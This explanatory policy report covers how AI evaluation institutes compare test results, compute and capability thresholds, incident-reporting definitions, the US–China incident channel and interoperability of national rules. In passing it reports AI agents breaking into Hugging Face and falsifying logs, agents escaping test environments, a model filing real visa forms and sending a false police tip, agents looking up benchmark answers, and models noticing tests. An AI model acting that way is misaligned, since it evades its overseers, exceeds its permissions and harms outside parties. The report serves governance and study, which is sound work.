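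The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators adjust prompts and settings. If they do this on the questions that produce the final score, they may end up with a prompt that works only on those questions. The Network therefore suggests dividing a test into separate parts. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune on 70% to 80% of the total and keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the final test. They should record every setting they tried, including those they rejected, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

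Evaluators should begin the run with a small batch to catch errors before they pay for the full test. They should also keep complete logs and record the model's version, its settings and the company serving it. The company matters because two cloud providers may offer versions of the same open model that differ in quality.

Testers debug throughout the run and rely heavily on reading transcripts. One Intercode puzzle referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of software faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The puzzles were still solvable, but someone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken some of those failures for a lack of skill in the models.

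Under the guidance, which has no separate chapter on reporting, evaluators should publish a margin of uncertainty with each score. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the members had already agreed in February 2026 that reports should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

The document excludes much of what worries governments, including agents, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). It also excludes experiments on whether AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, advice on building new tests, and the interpretation of results. Someone who follows every step will have a well-documented score but no agreed method for deciding how dangerous the model is.

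The members started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first, and because much of the advice applies to agents as well. They plan to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But the Hugging Face breach happened in the month they finished the document, and breaches of that kind involve the agents and propensities that the document leaves out.

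### Is the gap chance or method?

Suppose two institutes each draw 200 questions at random from the same large pool, with no overlap, and test the same model. One reports a score of 62% and the other 71%. Their governments have agreed that a model needs extra precautions once it reaches 65%, so the model needs them according to the second result but not the first.

The institutes can check how much of the gap might be luck. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a result. For the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂, each based on n questions, it is

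√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With 200 questions each, the standard error of the gap is 4.7 percentage points, so the nine-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors. If the two methods were equivalent, luck in the choice of questions would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in 18. The institutes therefore have no firm evidence that their methods differ, even though their results lead to opposite decisions.

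If the institutes got those same scores with 1,000 questions each, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the gap about 4.3 standard errors. Luck would produce a gap that large only about once in 50,000 times, so the institutes should look for a difference in method, as the three teams did with the maths problems. Adding more questions would make the score from a faulty method more precise but would not correct it.

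A common protocol removes accidental differences in prompts, limits and marking, and it can also have both institutes use the same questions. Suppose they share one set of 200 and again score 62% and 71%. They disagree on 30 questions, of which the second institute marks the model correct on 24 and the first on six. The gap is now about 3.3 standard errors, because neither institute can have drawn an easier set. The institutes can therefore detect a difference in method that they could not have established with separate samples of the same size.

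Institutes with short tests, however, have to choose between careful elicitation and a precise result, because questions used for tuning cannot count toward the final score. Under the Network's suggested split, a test of 200 questions leaves only 40 to 60 for that score. If each institute scored its own set of 50 questions, the nine-point gap would be slightly less than one standard error. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that very large tests need a smaller share for tuning.

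Even with a protocol, governments also have to decide where the threshold should be and what happens when a result is too uncertain to place a model above or below it. Unless they settle this before they see the scores, each will be tempted to pick the result it prefers.

### What a common protocol cannot fix

Institutes that agree on most details of a test can still get different results if they build their own software. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested this in 2026 with three models and 12 office tasks involving sensitive information, such as scheduling a meeting without revealing a private memo to outsiders. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that both institutes used the same scenarios, scoring criteria and AI judge but set up the agents separately. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model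 was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's 60 runs and 35.0% of South Korea's.

That gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but still a possible one because this was the largest gap in six comparisons. In the other five, the two institutes' results were within five points. The shared protocol therefore worked fairly well, but not well enough to guarantee the same ranking. The model that scored highest on correctness in all of Singapore's results came second on the Korean-designed tasks when South Korea ran them.

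Tests can also become saturated, meaning that strong models all score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. The members acknowledged that the maths problems of November 2024 were probably saturated, which did little harm because the exercise was about method. But if two models both score 96%, even perfect agreement between institutes will not show which model is more capable.

Answers to test questions also leak. Staff at NIST found agents looking up published solutions to Cybench puzzles online. They found only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 solving puzzles this way, and both were newer and more capable than the other models. The Network had used Cybench in both of its 2025 exercises. Evaluators can cut off internet access, but this does not help if the answers were in the model's training data.

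Keeping the questions secret would protect them but also stop outsiders from repeating the test. Canada's institute recommends openness in general while withholding sensitive material, such as test questions about chemical or biological hazards. Outsiders will therefore find it hardest to check the results on some of the most serious risks.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested. Seah and colleagues describe an agent that followed a request to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, while calling the task an exercise and urging responsible use of "such simulations". They counted at least seven cases in English in which one of their two agents seemed aware of the simulation. The Network asks evaluators to report such remarks, but a model may notice a test without saying so. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, institutes that use the same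 protocol may all get the same misleading score and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Limited access to models can also make results harder to compare. The Network's first two exercises used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without asking the developer. Evaluators who test a closed model need an account that the company can restrict, and they may need the company to switch off safeguards. *AI Safety* (2026) describes cyber tests by the UK institute in which the providers' filters for hacking requests were off so that the testers could measure the models' full ability. An institute testing the same model without that permission might record a refusal and report a lower ability.

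The Network cannot compel a company to give its members equal access. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators must also be able to repeat tests and publish their findings without approval from whoever supplies the models and computing power. Few evaluators can do this. Developers therefore keep some control over which results outsiders can compare.

### From safety to measurement

At the San Diego meeting in December 2025, the members gave the Network its current name, which includes "measurement" but not "safety", and the UK became its coordinator. The American institute, which hosted the meeting, had dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

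In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the institute says it takes part in the Network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests there.

The change may have kept the United States involved, and the evidence for this is circumstantial but fairly strong. The US was missing from the July 2025 exercise, but five months later it hosted the meeting, and its draft guidance became a basis for the Network's own. On 12 February 2026 it voted against the members of the UN Panel, and the next day its institute published the Network's points of agreement. The administration was still willing to work on testing methods with nine partners, even though it had rejected a global scientific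 panel. US involvement matters because a common method would have limited use if the leading developers' own government ignored it.

Others may see the change as a retreat. In February 2025 the members tested whether models would help with crimes, and in July whether agents would commit fraud or leak private data. The first guidance under the new name mainly covers tests of what models can do, and excludes tests of their safeguards and of how they tend to behave. It also presents evaluation largely as a way to support "trusted adoption" of AI, and gives less prominence to finding dangers.

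However, the November 2024 exercise, held under the old name, consisted of maths, reading and multilingual questions, and the members said then that they were not trying to produce new safety findings. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes the new name in *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* as a longer-term commitment to rigorously evaluating both capabilities and risks. Singapore and South Korea also kept testing the safety of agents in 2026. The narrowing is clearest in what all ten members have agreed to publish, and the planned guidance on agents may reverse part of it.

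The American aims could also limit who accepts the results. China, which is outside the Network, has little reason to trust testing methods that a leading member promotes as a way to counter authoritarian influence.

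## How definitions, thresholds and incident reports settle what is governed

Governments that accept the same test result can still disagree about what to do with it. They may define the terms in their laws differently, or one may accept a risk that another finds intolerable, and better measurement resolves neither dispute.

### Facts, words and acceptable risk

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 raised questions of fact, wording and acceptable risk, which each need a different kind of answer.

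The factual questions were about what the agents did. OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. VOA, citing Reuters, described nearly 700 agents that broke in and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The investigations were limited in scope and left important questions open, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI. Scientists from any country could probably answer most of these questions if they had the full records.

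Those answers would not establish whether the breach was a reportable incident. Californian officials said it fell below their state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that the EU's definition covered the breach, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. People who agree on everything the agents did can still disagree about the definition of a reportable incident. Negotiators could end that dispute by writing one definition for both California and the EU.

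Suppose that they had, and that scientists had also established that each test of this kind has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in a reportable breach. A company that ran 500 such tests a year would have a 39% chance of at least one breach. The government of the company's home country might accept that risk to find dangerous abilities before release. The government of a country that earns nothing from the company, but whose hospitals are exposed to a breach, might not. Neither government has its facts or definitions wrong, so more research and better drafting won't resolve their disagreement. If nobody else decides whether the tests should go ahead, the company decides by running them.

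Drafters often decide how much risk is acceptable when they define a term. The California law SB 53 calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. No experiment could show that 50 is a better number than five or 500. California's legislators can choose it because voters can remove them, but an international committee of experts that adopted the same number would lack that mandate.

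### How the OECD definition travelled

The OECD's definition of an AI system shows how well drafting can work. The 2019 version, written for the OECD's AI principles, described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". This wording fit chatbots poorly, because they mainly produce text and images, and because training can give a model objectives that nobody wrote down. In November 2023 the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs and changed the objectives to "explicit or implicit" ones. The new text also made inference from input the central feature.

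The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches. Critics objected that the list covered a lot of ordinary software. Negotiators dropped it and based the final definition on the OECD's wording. The Council of Europe's drafters copied the OECD text almost word for word.

The EU's definition differs from the OECD and Council of Europe versions in a way that could matter in court. Those versions use a separate sentence to cover how AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The AI Act moves both ideas into the definition itself, so a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" but only "may" adapt. A company can therefore argue that its software is not AI under EU law because it has no autonomy, an argument that the Council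 of Europe convention's wording supports less directly. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude basic data processing and some simple prediction systems, but they do not bind the courts.

The wording is still changing. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes AI systems in nearly the same terms but adds "actions" to the outputs, which suits agents that send emails or run code.

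Governments accepted a common definition fairly easily because it imposes no duty by itself, and each law can still exempt whole fields such as national defence. Narrower categories are harder to agree on, especially the category of models powerful enough to need extra rules.

### Thresholds of computing power

Legislators have mostly drawn that line by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, a simple estimate is

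C = 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about

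6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is close to Llama-3.1 405B, the model in the testing network's first exercise. Meta gave a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ for that model. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those active parameters.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶. The example model falls between the two, so its developer would have extra duties in Europe but none under California's law. A model with the same number of parameters would reach the EU threshold at about 4 trillion training tokens and California's at about 42 trillion.

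Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and two competent people will get nearly the same answer, which often isn't true of test scores. But it is only a proxy for what legislators care about, and it becomes a worse one every year.

One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued for two years, a developer could match the example model with 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold.

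Developers can also make models more capable in ways that the formula doesn't count. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, but 6ND leaves out the computation used to generate the attempts. California's law does count computation from this later training. Neither threshold includes the computation a model uses while answering, although the UN Panel names this as one of the sources of recent progress.

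Distillation further weakens training computation as a proxy, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and gain some of the large model's ability without repeating its training. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that three US agencies accused six Chinese firms in September 2026 of distilling American models, and that China called the accusation groundless. Training computation also does not show how many copies of a model will run together or what they can access, and both mattered when hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face.

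Legislators can't fix all this by moving the threshold, because lowering it would bring in many harmless models and raising it would miss more of the small, capable ones. To allow for some error in both directions, the EU lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it as posing one.

### Thresholds of capability

AI companies set their own thresholds based on what a model can do. The UN Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed "internally defined risk thresholds". In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI rated a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company promised to add extra safeguards before releasing such a model.

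A capability threshold is much closer to the danger than a count of the operations used in training. But a company cannot know whether a model crosses the threshold until it has tested the model, and a result near the line may depend on chance or on how testers elicit the capability. The company also writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and can change the rule. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

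Chinese developers are working on similar schemes. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* describes a framework from the AI company Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish a green model in full. They release a yellow model in stages, or offer it only through their own servers while they evaluate it. They hold back a red model for review.

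If American and Chinese companies used the same tests and the same cut-offs, a model rated "red" in one country would also be "red" in the other. At present, two companies could put the same model in different categories without either breaking its own rules. Scientists can help them agree on the tests, but where to set the cut-offs depends on how much risk is acceptable.

### What counts as an incident

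Thresholds sort models before anything goes wrong. Incident reports are supposed to show regulators and other developers what happened when something did go wrong, and they depend on another set of definitions.

In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The EU AI Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers many of the same harms but sets a higher bar. For example, harm to health or property must be "serious", and disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which frustrates companies that have to build reporting systems around them.

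Only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several American states have since passed laws, and federal agencies have issued guidance.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
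| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | Fixed deadlines; the first report may be incomplete | National market surveillance authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities |
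| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Control incident or near-miss | Voluntary | Three federal agencies |

California's definition includes loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round safeguards, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition so far. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to expand the law to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

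The federal guidance defines a control incident by the model's conduct instead of the harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that one occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An event caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions does not count. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

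Hoefer applies the definition to an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications over the summer. The State Department processed none of them. Nobody hacked the model or came to harm, so most harm-based rules would not cover the episode. But it showed that a model would leave its test environment to finish a task, which other developers would want to know.

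### From report to shared lesson

Under the EU rules for high-risk systems, the reporting period starts when a company knows of a potentially serious incident and finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The company then files a first report, investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Commission has published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models.

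Deadlines that run from discovery do little about slow detection. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the company noticed, when such a deadline would not yet have begun. A duty to monitor models would probably have saved more time in that case than a shorter deadline.

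A regulator may also learn too little from a report it receives. The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding.

Even a full report may go no further than the regulator. GovAI points out that EU law does not require developers to undergo an independent outside investigation or to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Its brief recommends both, along with mandatory reporting of near-misses and rules on which data developers must preserve. The US guidance calls for much of the material such an investigation would need, including tamper-resistant logs and an analysis of root causes, and for developers to strengthen their controls before a system resumes operation.

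Companies have a reason to leave details out of incident reports. A candid report records what engineers knew and when, which helps other developers prevent similar failures but also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report early and honestly. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has taken a smaller step by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

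The OECD has tried to make incident reports from different countries comparable. Its 2025 common reporting framework has 29 criteria, including the type of harm, its severity and the AI system involved. Countries can use it while keeping their own laws on who must report. If two regulators record the same fields, a researcher can check whether the same kind of failure keeps happening in both places.

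The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects cases from news coverage. Its recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). This rise is poor evidence that AI became more dangerous per use, because far more people used AI in 2024 and far more journalists wrote about it. The monitor also can't record incidents that companies keep quiet. For example, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

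### A severity scale for AI

Even with a common record of incidents, people must still decide which ones matter most. Proposals for a severity scale often draw on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

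Officials rate a nuclear event by its effects on people and the environment, by damage to the barriers inside the plant, and by how many layers of protection failed. They can therefore give a near-disaster a rating of 3 even if no radiation escapes, as they did after a fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain in 1989. An AI scale that counted only deaths and injuries would give the Hugging Face breach a very low rating, but one built like the nuclear scale would give it a substantial rating because the agents escaped their test environment, used credentials that were not theirs and tampered with the logs.

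The nuclear comparison works less well for harm itself. Nuclear officials can measure a release of radiation in standard units, but no single unit covers AI incidents, which include fraud, sexual imagery, leaked records and false police tips. Experts who ranked a thousand leaked medical files against one wrongful arrest would be making a value judgement, and other countries might reasonably rank them differently. A scale for AI would probably be most useful for rating failed safeguards, because engineers can at least agree on what happened.

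Countries also rate their own nuclear events. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 and took a month to raise it to level 7. An AI company or its home government would have similar reasons to give an incident a low rating at first.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have the greatest need to agree on what counts as a serious incident. In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, at their Washington summit, the presidents agreed to both the notification system and the dialogue, which was to meet by November.

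The two governments described the deal in similar terms, but the Chinese foreign ministry wrote of "AI", while the White House used "SI", for "super intelligence", and said that both leaders had agreed to that term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The missing definition of an incident matters more than the name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident would trigger the channel and what form the notifications would take.

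Analysts who spoke to VOA differed on what would trigger notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese website as they did into Hugging Face, Washington would have had to notify Beijing under Triolo's trigger but perhaps not under Chan's.

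In a November speech, Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) from the Chinese state outlet Global Times.

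The clearest new commitment concerned military AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or how they would apply. He told NBC it was good to have guardrails "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said the two leaders had not gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece reported.

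Even with a good definition, governments can pass on only what they know. Before a warning can cross the Pacific, a company has to detect the incident and tell its government, and officials then have to judge it serious enough and decide to share it. If each of those four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, 41% of incidents would lead to a warning.

The weakest step may be between company and government. Lee and Hedlin argue that leading AI companies in both countries do not provide the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. A White House task force has told companies to disclose incidents and called this a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that no penalty or means of checking compliance has been specified.

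China's government has broad power over technology companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs.

A channel could still do some good without compulsory reporting. Companies sometimes report incidents voluntarily, as Anthropic did over the visa forms, and a country under attack could use the channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate. But the government at the other end would have to get an answer from the company quickly. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, OpenAI took a month after discovering the breach to tell Australia, a close American ally, and did so by email to a general public inbox.

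The line may also fail. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University nevertheless thinks a notification system is feasible because it requires the two countries only to accept that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first. Triolo would have each government first require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then agree on which ones to pass on.

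## How national rules are made to work together

National rules are interoperable when a company can use some of the work it did to comply with one country's rules to comply with another's, even if the two governments keep different definitions and thresholds. The table lists five ways to achieve this, from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Law needed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
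| Mapping | Two existing frameworks | A table of matching items | None |
| Reporting template | A company's account of its practices | A report in a common form | None if voluntary; a statute to make reports compulsory |
| Technical standard | Experts' agreement on a procedure | A text that auditors can check a company against | None to use it; a law must refer to it before compliance has legal effect |
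| Recognition of testers | Proof that a foreign laboratory is competent | Test results that the home regulator accepts under its own rules | Power to accept foreign testers, usually through a treaty |
| Acceptance of decisions | A foreign authority's approval | Permission to sell without a second approval | A statute or treaty that gives the foreign decision effect at home |

With the first three tools, each government still does all its own checking. Recognition means accepting some checks done abroad, so it requires more trust and more legal provisions.

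### Mappings and reporting templates

A mapping, or crosswalk, lists the items in one framework beside the closest items in another. NIST (2025) published one that links its guidance on generative AI to AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The two agencies had completed their first mapping in October 2023. That first mapping was meant to show companies how adopting one framework could help them meet the other's criteria, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*.

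The seven-page 2025 mapping consists almost entirely of item numbers and does not rate how closely the items match. It links four American actions on environmental effects, including estimating energy and water use and checking carbon offsets, to the same Singaporean item. A company that has satisfied that item cannot assume it has done all four.

Other matches are looser still. A mapping that Microsoft supplied to NIST pairs the safe decommissioning of AI systems with an international management standard's clause on operation and monitoring. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page warns that a listing does not mean either text fully covers the other. Japan and the United States took more care over meaning. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* sets American definitions of words such as "reliability" beside the principles in Japan's guidelines for business. But even an excellent mapping doesn't oblige a regulator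 to accept anything.

A reporting template goes further because companies all answer the same questions. The best-known one comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, began in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD built a reporting framework around those actions. Companies describe, among other things, how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

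The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. After it simplified the form, it received 31 between June and September 2026, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026). The OECD asks companies to update their reports annually, so adding the two figures could count the same company twice. The figures are also a poor measure of how well the reports cover frontier models. The more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to use the new form include OpenAI and Microsoft, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school.

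Readers had trouble comparing the first reports. UDLAP, a Mexican university, noted that most described risk management in general terms and gave few numbers. The new form combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many companies say they follow a practice, though nobody is required to check whether they do.

A company can use evidence it prepared for the EU to help fill in a Hiroshima report, but filing that report does not discharge any duty under EU law. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) describes a comparison by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, which found that 80% of the Hiroshima questions concern matters covered by the EU's rules. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly, which is about 46% of all the questions.

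### Standards and their delays

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage its work on AI. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audits, and an outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. The certificate can help a customer judge whether a supplier has sensible procedures, but it does not show how dangerous any particular model is, and two certified companies could sell models with very different hacking abilities.

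The EU gives some standards a stronger role. When a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC must first publish the text. The Commission then checks it against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which brings the presumption into effect.

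The standards expert Adam Leon Smith explains that the EU could not simply adopt existing international standards, partly because they omitted some of what the AI Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation manage risks in light of its own objectives, while the Act is concerned with other people's health, safety and rights.

Writing new standards took longer than planned. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring and education, were due to begin that same month, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards before they had to comply.

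In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work by skipping the usual final vote on drafts that passed public consultation and leaving any comments for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They adopted a standard on quality management, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October as the date it took effect. By then the EU had agreed to postpone most of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028 (Vaidya, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The delay was at least in part because the technical work was not finished.

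### Recognising testers and decisions

Governments often accept foreign testers for ordinary goods. Under an agreement between the EU and Japan in force since 2002, approved Japanese bodies can certify certain electrical products and radio equipment against European rules. Neither side has to adopt the other's rules, and they only need to agree that the testers are competent.

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU may be authorised to assess high-risk AI systems. This does not help developers of frontier models. The AI Office judges their evidence itself, and the Act has no official testing bodies for general-purpose models that another country could recognise.

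Perhaps few countries have much to offer in return. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. A regulator would be unwise to accept a foreign certificate if the foreign government could not check the laboratory that issued it.

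Authorities accept each other's decisions even more rarely. In data protection, the EU decided in 2019 that Japan's law gives personal data essentially equivalent protection, so companies can transfer data there without further authorisation. California's SB 53 contains a narrow clause of this kind for AI. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document, and does so, counts as complying with the state's reporting duty. The clause doesn't cover foreign rules, so meeting the EU's reporting requirements doesn't count as meeting California's.

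### How the EU gives a voluntary method legal weight

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but it does not set out those protocols. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) fills much of the gap by requiring evaluations to have three qualities.

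- Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of flaws that could undermine it. Evaluators can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs and a close reading of the model's outputs.
- External validity means that a result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluators can document how the test environment differs from the real world.
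- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can show this through an independent repeat or by securely giving the AI Office enough material.

Researchers proposed these qualities before the law had any connection to them. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) recommended all three for evaluations in the EU, along with a fourth, portability, that the code did not adopt. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, published in May 2025, two months before the code, collected practices that might promote these qualities, drawing on psychology, economics and biology as well as computer science.

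Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But developers that sign and follow it have a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's duties, while others must convince the Commission by other means. The Commission has been able to demand information and access to models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The think tank interface (2025) contrasts the code with the Hiroshima process, which has no such law behind it.

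The code also makes vague duties precise. The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The testing network's method document of July 2026 mentions the code's three requirements in a footnote. A developer could therefore follow advice that the American institute helped to write and use the resulting records as evidence before the AI Office in Brussels. The office would still have to decide whether the records were good enough, and the network's advice excludes agents and tests of safeguards, both of which the code covers.

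### One test, three jurisdictions

Suppose a large developer hires an outside laboratory to test a new model's hacking ability and wants to use the result in the EU, Japan and California without repeating the test. For this to work, five things have to match.

| What must match | EU, under the code | California | Japan | Where acceptance fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Several versions, including those with the fewest safeguards | The model being released, plus summaries of risks from internal use | Depends on the company's role under voluntary guidelines | A test of only the public version is too narrow for the EU |
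| Method | Valid, reproducible and with state-of-the-art elicitation | Chosen and described by the developer | Not fixed by law | A method acceptable in California may be too weak for the EU |
| Tester's competence | Relevant expertise and independence from the developer | No set qualifications, but the developer must disclose outside testers' involvement | No set qualifications | No government's approval of a tester binds the others |
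| Format | A report to the AI Office | A public report on the developer's website | A Hiroshima report, if the company chooses | The developer must write separate documents |
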